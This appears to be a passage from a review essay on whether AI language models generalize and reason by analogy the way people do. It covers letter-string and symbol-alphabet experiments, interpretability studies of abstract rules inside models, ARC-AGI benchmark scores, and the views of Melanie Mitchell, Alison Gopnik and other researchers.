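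Human accuracy on these problems was not very high. In the first version of the reply, from 2024, GPT-4 with code got 20 of 60 problems with one-letter steps wrong, and 30 of 60 with two-letter steps. It failed all 20 problems that asked it to repair a sequence with one wrong letter, though 16 of its answers followed some other rule that fitted the example. It also failed nine of the ten problems that asked it to extend a sequence by a two-letter step. It had not used code to measure the step in any of those nine, which supports the counting explanation.

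People had solved only about half of the problems with two-letter steps, whereas Hodel and West reported steady performance. The instructions may explain some of the difference. Hodel and West gave their students an extra example to introduce the new alphabet, but Webb and colleagues gave only one example, which used no shuffled letters.

### What the two sides still dispute

Both sides accept that GPT-4 did badly on problems that used a shuffled alphabet when it could not run code, and much better when it could. They disagree about whether working out the order of the letters is part of the analogy or a separate task.

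Lewis and Mitchell deny that the problems require counting. A solver can see that s follows c in an altered alphabet without knowing that p is the 21st letter. It needs only the list in front of it and the general idea of a successor, which the altered alphabets were meant to test. Lewis and Mitchell add that Hofstadter and Mitchell designed letter-string puzzles to keep arithmetic out. GPT-4's near-perfect answers about neighbouring letters seem to support this argument, because a model that can name the next letter has what it needs to finish the worked problem.

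But it first has to find the rule, and for that it must recognise that n is one step after t. Webb and colleagues found that when GPT-4 was given two letters no more than two places apart in a shuffled alphabet, it gave the correct distance between them only 11% of the time. So GPT-4 could move from one letter to the next but could seldom identify how two given letters were related. Webb and colleagues consider this a weakness in an auxiliary skill. Mitchell's own group makes a similar allowance when it attributes o3's low scores on image puzzles to poor vision. But recognising a relation between two things is much closer to analogy than reading a picture is, so Lewis and Mitchell have good grounds for counting it as part of the test.

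The two sides also interpret the use of code differently. Code turns an unfamiliar puzzle about letters into a familiar one about numbers, and a sceptic can say that GPT-4 then solved only the familiar one. Webb and colleagues reply that people do this too, and that mapping a new problem onto a familiar one is what analogy is for. Their experiment counters the charge that GPT-4 could only repeat puzzles from its training data, especially since GPT-4 did equally well on a second alphabet they made up. But it does not explain the results on matrices with an empty cell in the middle or on choosing between two stories, because neither task involves positions in an alphabet. Webb and colleagues also did not try code on the symbol alphabets.

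### Children, adults and unfamiliar alphabets

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, brought children into the comparison. Mitchell is one of the authors. They gave five short letter-string puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine and 62 adults, first in the Latin alphabet, then in the Greek alphabet and finally in an invented list of symbols:

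\* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { ? = :

In one symbol puzzle, \* @ changes to \* %, and the solver has to change ~ $ in the same way. The answer is ~ {. Four language models solved many versions of each puzzle, with these average scores:

| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
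| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children did as well with symbols as with letters, but all four models did worse with symbols. GPT-4o scored well above the children on letters and well below them on symbols. The models had no trouble with rules about repeating a symbol, for which the order of the list doesn't matter. They struggled when a rule called for the previous symbol or the one two places on. Stevenson and colleagues infer that the models could not readily treat a new list as an alphabet. Trouble finding a place in the list explains some of the errors, but probably not all. Claude 3.5 could name nearby items about equally well in all three lists, yet its analogy score fell by 22 points.

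The models had some advantages, including a worked example that the people did not get. But the researchers limited each answer to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), which left no room to work through a puzzle step by step in writing. The study therefore shows what these models could do immediately, whereas a child could pause to look along the list of symbols.

Models did better on puzzles that draw on knowledge of the world. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024), Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues showed people and models a list in which "horse" goes with four asterisks, "ant" with six exclamation marks and "chicken" with two exclamation marks, then asked for the symbols that go with "human". The answer is two asterisks, because asterisks mark mammals and the number of symbols equals the number of legs. The best model matched people in every version of this task. According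 to *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey of the field, the best model was Anthropic's Claude 3, while GPT-4 and Llama 405B fell short.

In a related task, however, changing the order of the examples or adding an irrelevant one hurt the models' performance more than people's. Musker and colleagues conclude that language models show one way analogy could arise from general learning, but probably not the way it works in people. This intermediate position fits the mixed results on digit matrices and stories better than either side's stronger claims do.

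### Newer models on the same problems

None of the models in these studies was a reasoning model. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave Webb and colleagues' shuffled-alphabet problems to five newer systems, with 600 problems for each step size.

| Model | One-letter steps | Two-letter steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 97% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 85% |
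| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 63% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59% | 30% |

People in Webb and colleagues' experiment solved 51.5% of the problems with two-letter steps, so four of the five models beat them. GPT-5.4 reached 89% on one-letter steps even at its lowest reasoning setting, and the set-up Long and colleagues describe includes no tools for running code. A shuffled alphabet is clearly no longer a barrier for the best language models. The counting explanation roughly predicts this, since a reasoning model can write out the order of the letters before it looks for the rule.

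Familiarity with the puzzles could also have helped the newer models. Hodel and West put their problems online in 2023, and Long and colleagues tested only one shuffled alphabet, so the models may have seen these puzzles in training. A better test would use many newly shuffled alphabets. Lewis and Mitchell's study had 28. The weaker models also often failed to repair sequences with a wrong letter when the steps were two letters long. Qwen repaired only 3% of these sequences, and Kimi repaired 48%.

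No one appears to have published results for reasoning models on the symbol alphabets, the matrices with a moved blank or the reordered stories, so the evidence on those problems still comes from models released between 2022 and 2024.

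## How near human-like generalization is, and why researchers disagree

Test scores have not settled whether AI models form abstractions. In the 2026 Quanta Magazine podcast interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, Mitchell said she hoped for progress in mechanistic interpretability, which examines activity inside a neural network much as neuroscience examines the brain. A few studies have already used it to look for abstract rules.

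### Whether models hold abstractions internally

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download. Taylor Webb, who defended GPT-3 in the dispute over letter strings, was a co-author. The researchers gave the model sequences of random words that followed one of two patterns, ABA or ABB. For example, after "cup tree cup" and "door lamp door", "fish road" should continue with "fish". Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with this task, yet the model got 95% right.

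The researchers traced this to three sets of attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another:

1. In the early layers, some heads compare the words within each example and mark the third word with its role. In "cup tree cup", the third word gets role A because it matches the first.
2. In the middle layers, other heads work with the roles alone. Both examples ended in A, so A should come next.
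3. In the late layers, a third set finds the word that has role A in the unfinished sequence, which is "fish", and the model outputs it.

To check that the model relies on these steps, Yang and colleagues copied internal activity between two prompts in which the same word played different roles. The model's answer shifted towards the one the other rule would give. When they switched off the heads they had identified, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Switching off other heads in the same layers had no such effect until almost all of them were off.

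A rule that a model draws from two examples and applies to arbitrary new words is an abstraction, though a very simple one, of a kind that seven-month-old babies can learn. The roles also kept some trace of the particular words, which Yang and colleagues compare to the way content affects human reasoning.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on similar sequences to find out when such a mechanism develops. They found that this depended mainly on how varied the training data were. In some runs, each word appeared in only one role, A or B, so a network could succeed by memorising which words went where. These networks scored near the maximum on new sequences of the same kind. But when Li and Webb swapped the role inside the network, the answer almost never changed, whereas in networks trained without fixed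 roles it changed 98% of the time. Networks trained on only 100 words with fixed roles also failed when the words switched roles.

This clearly demonstrates Mitchell's point that equal scores can hide different abilities. It also gives her opponents some support, because large language models learn from extremely varied data. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found causal evidence of structured concepts in Llama 3.1 70B on a less artificial task, which was to supply a word such as "moon" from a description.

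The evidence for grid puzzles is weaker. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that makes puzzles by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an operation to perform on them. It produced 1,600 puzzles, 100 for each of the 16 ConceptARC concepts. The researchers reviewed every puzzle by hand and released the set as ConceptARC-100. An independent annotator recognised the intended concept in about 97% of the puzzles. Moskvichev and colleagues had doubted that a program could produce interesting variations on a concept.

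They tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test inputs. It scored 83% on "center" but only 36% on "same and different" and 33% on "count". Each puzzle has ten test inputs. Qwen solved at least one of the ten on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%.

The last figure looks damaging because someone who has the right rule should be able to solve all ten. But occasional slips add up, as with PotARCin's five uses: a solver that applied every rule correctly 90% of the time would get all ten right on only 35% of the puzzles. The study gives no human scores, so it does not show how far Qwen fell short of people.

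Mondorf and colleagues also recorded Qwen's internal activity after it read a puzzle's three examples. In the middle layers, puzzles that shared an operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, produced similar activity. The activity for a puzzle was closer to that for one with the same operation than to that for one with a different operation 73% of the time (chance is 50%). For puzzles that shared a ConceptARC concept, such as "inside and outside", the figure was 64.5%. The grouping by operation hardly weakened when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike.

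So the model's main categories differ from the designers', although it shows some trace of theirs too. "Move" is as much an abstraction as "inside", since it applies to many different scenes. But Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge finding only a correlation. Nobody has yet intervened on these groupings to see whether the model's answers change, as Yang and colleagues did with their simpler rules.

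### What rising scores show

Qwen3.5-27B is far from the strongest model of late 2026, and the strongest score close to the maximum on Chollet's tests. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder grid puzzles than the original. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle. Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3%. By December 2025, the highest score that ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded, had verified for a commercial model was 37.6%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8%.

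ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. *Schema* (2026) describes them as games in which players have to act to discover how each one works and what its goal is, and later levels recombine what players learned on earlier ones. The score compares how many actions a solver takes with how many first-time human players needed. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a solver that takes twice as many gets about a quarter of the credit. When *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) appeared in March, people could solve all the games and frontier models scored under 1%.

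| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% | 97.7% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the adapted November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives the standard November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

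According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model in the standard set-up carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the adapted set-up preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The choice between them resembles the argument over whether GPT-4 should have been allowed to run code on letter-string problems. The standard set-up treats every model alike, but human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The adapted score is the better guide to what a model is able to do, by the same distinction between performance and competence that Mitchell applies to babies and to o3's poor visual perception.

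Chollet judges such scores by his definition of intelligence, which is efficiency in acquiring new skills. *ARC-AGI-3* says that a system beats the test when it needs no more actions than people do on games it has never seen. GPT-6 Astra comes very close to that standard, having used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that artificial general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The ARC-AGI-3 games were such tasks for about six months. A new test that people pass and Astra fails would show that the gap remains.

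The games address one of Mitchell's objections better than grid puzzles do. An unintended rule that works on the first level will probably fail when later levels combine it with other rules, and every wasted move lowers the score. But the score counts only actions, so a model can reason at great length before each move without penalty. The adapted run of GPT-6 Astra cost about $19,000.

High scores on one ARC test are also a poor guide to scores on the next. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8%. ARC-AGI-3's harsh scoring exaggerates the drop, but people have no comparable trouble moving from the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 to the games in ARC-AGI-3. Purpose-built programs can also do well on the puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best competition entry solved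 91% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24% a year earlier.

### Theorems and office work

Some people think results matter more than whether a machine reaches them in a human-like way. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era based on Astra's 99.9%. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that she once asked a panel of prominent speakers whether AI would add to human understanding of the world, and they replied, "Why should we care about that?"

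Mathematics provides the best argument for this view. In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how it was found. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published the same month, the research group Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Fable 82%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings.

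Epoch's tasks come from one organisation, whose standards may be unusually high, but both results fit what two sceptics had said beforehand. Mitchell, speaking in the summer, repeated an old AI saying that "easy things are hard and hard things are easy". An AI had just solved a long-standing geometry problem by combining distant areas of mathematics. She considered combining them creative, but did not think such feats meant the average person should fear for their job. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), expected the model to do best where answers can be checked and to struggle with open-ended work.

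That contrast limits the argument from results. People who can check an answer have little need to know how the model reached it. When an answer is hard to check, as with a research report, users have to trust that the method that worked last time will work again, so it matters whether the model used the intended rule or a shortcut.

### What may still be missing

Mitchell gives her own account in *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review from June 2026. "Jagged" means that a model can be excellent at one problem and fail at another that looks much the same to a person. Researchers at Apple, for instance, found that every model they tested did substantially worse on simple word problems when they added irrelevant details, such as the fact that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. That study dates from 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026,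 but Epoch's results suggest that abilities are still very uneven.

She attributes the unevenness to how models learn. People are curious, have bodies, intervene in the world and care about what happens, while a language model starts out by predicting text. She writes that any world models (internal pictures of how things work) AI systems have are "not like ours". In March she told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that the generality of human intelligence comes more from people's social surroundings than from their individual minds. She was agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body, though she thinks a body makes learning more efficient. She thinks coping with novelty takes world models and analogy, and she doubted that language models had "that kind of capacity" yet.

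Five months later, GPT-6 Astra was a strong counterexample on world models. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. Marcus, who has argued for symbolic world models for years, called this vindicating but added that nobody knew how robust the ability was. So at least one model can build a useful world model of a new situation, provided the situation is small and has fixed rules. The games do not test looser analogies, such as extending the idea of a bridge from rivers to the gender gap. They also do not test the claim about social generality, because each person plays alone.

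Mitchell's older claim about transfer has become harder to test. In 2021 she said that machines could not transfer their exceptional abilities to new domains. When asked about this in 2026, she replied that models "trained on everything" may not need to transfer anything. A sceptic could use that argument to dismiss almost any success, so tests with private material, such as the unreleased ARC games, are especially valuable.

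Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, puts more weight on exploration. Her team showed four-year-olds on-screen machines that lit up for only some combinations of blocks, and gave AI models the same problems (Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). In a talk later described by the John Templeton Foundation, she said that children are "incredibly good" at thinking of something new when they have to, adults are less good, and large models are "terrible." She regards language models as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that recombines what people already know. She made the same case in July 2026 in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*.

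Gopnik's verdict on large models now looks too strong. ARC-AGI-3 requires a player to explore, form a guess and revise it, and the best models do this with fewer moves than most people. But Gopnik said she would change her mind if a system explored "the actual external world" on its own and changed its beliefs as a result. ARC-AGI-3 falls far short of that, because it is a grid game with a handful of possible moves.

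Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, attribute the gap to training data. Models learn from what people write and do, which reveals little of the thinking behind it. They list six neglected areas: metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, abductive reasoning (inferring a new explanation from observations), social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence. Among 37 benchmarks that AI companies reported for three leading models, they found that only two clearly tested these abilities. They propose training models on records of human thought, including eye movements, people thinking aloud and brain activity.

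In one of their experiments, they asked models to build a web page with three chess positions, each allowing checkmate in one move. The models wrote competent code, but the positions were often illegal. Claude Code kept producing illegal positions after repeated feedback, even though it had already loaded software that could check them.

Mineault and colleagues also compared how success declines as tasks get longer. One measure is the ratio of the task length at which a solver succeeds half the time to the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. This ratio would be about three if the risk of failure were constant from minute to minute. It is about five for models since GPT-4 and 25 for people. The researchers suggest that the ratio is higher for people because they notice and repair their mistakes. But the human curve also implies that people failed a fifth of the tasks that take only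 about four minutes, so their high ratio may partly reflect early failures by people who were careless or unsuited to the task.

Later results have weakened their evidence on cognitive flexibility. The August 2026 version of the paper still said that models struggle with new rules on the ARC tests, but within months several models passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2, one of the two benchmarks it singled out. The point about metacognition has held up better, as Epoch's models often kept their first attempt and preferred their own output to better human work.

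Mitchell gives no date for human-level AI in the essay or in either interview, and is more interested in why other people's predictions fail. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would do any human work within 20 years. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, and there is now a shortage of radiologists. Mitchell argues that people who make such forecasts treat a job as a list of separate tasks and rely too much on benchmark scores. She told Quanta Magazine that a big question for her was what it would mean for other fields if machines took over pure mathematics. One possibility she raised is that it would be like Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which did not necessarily mean that AI would make progress in other fields.
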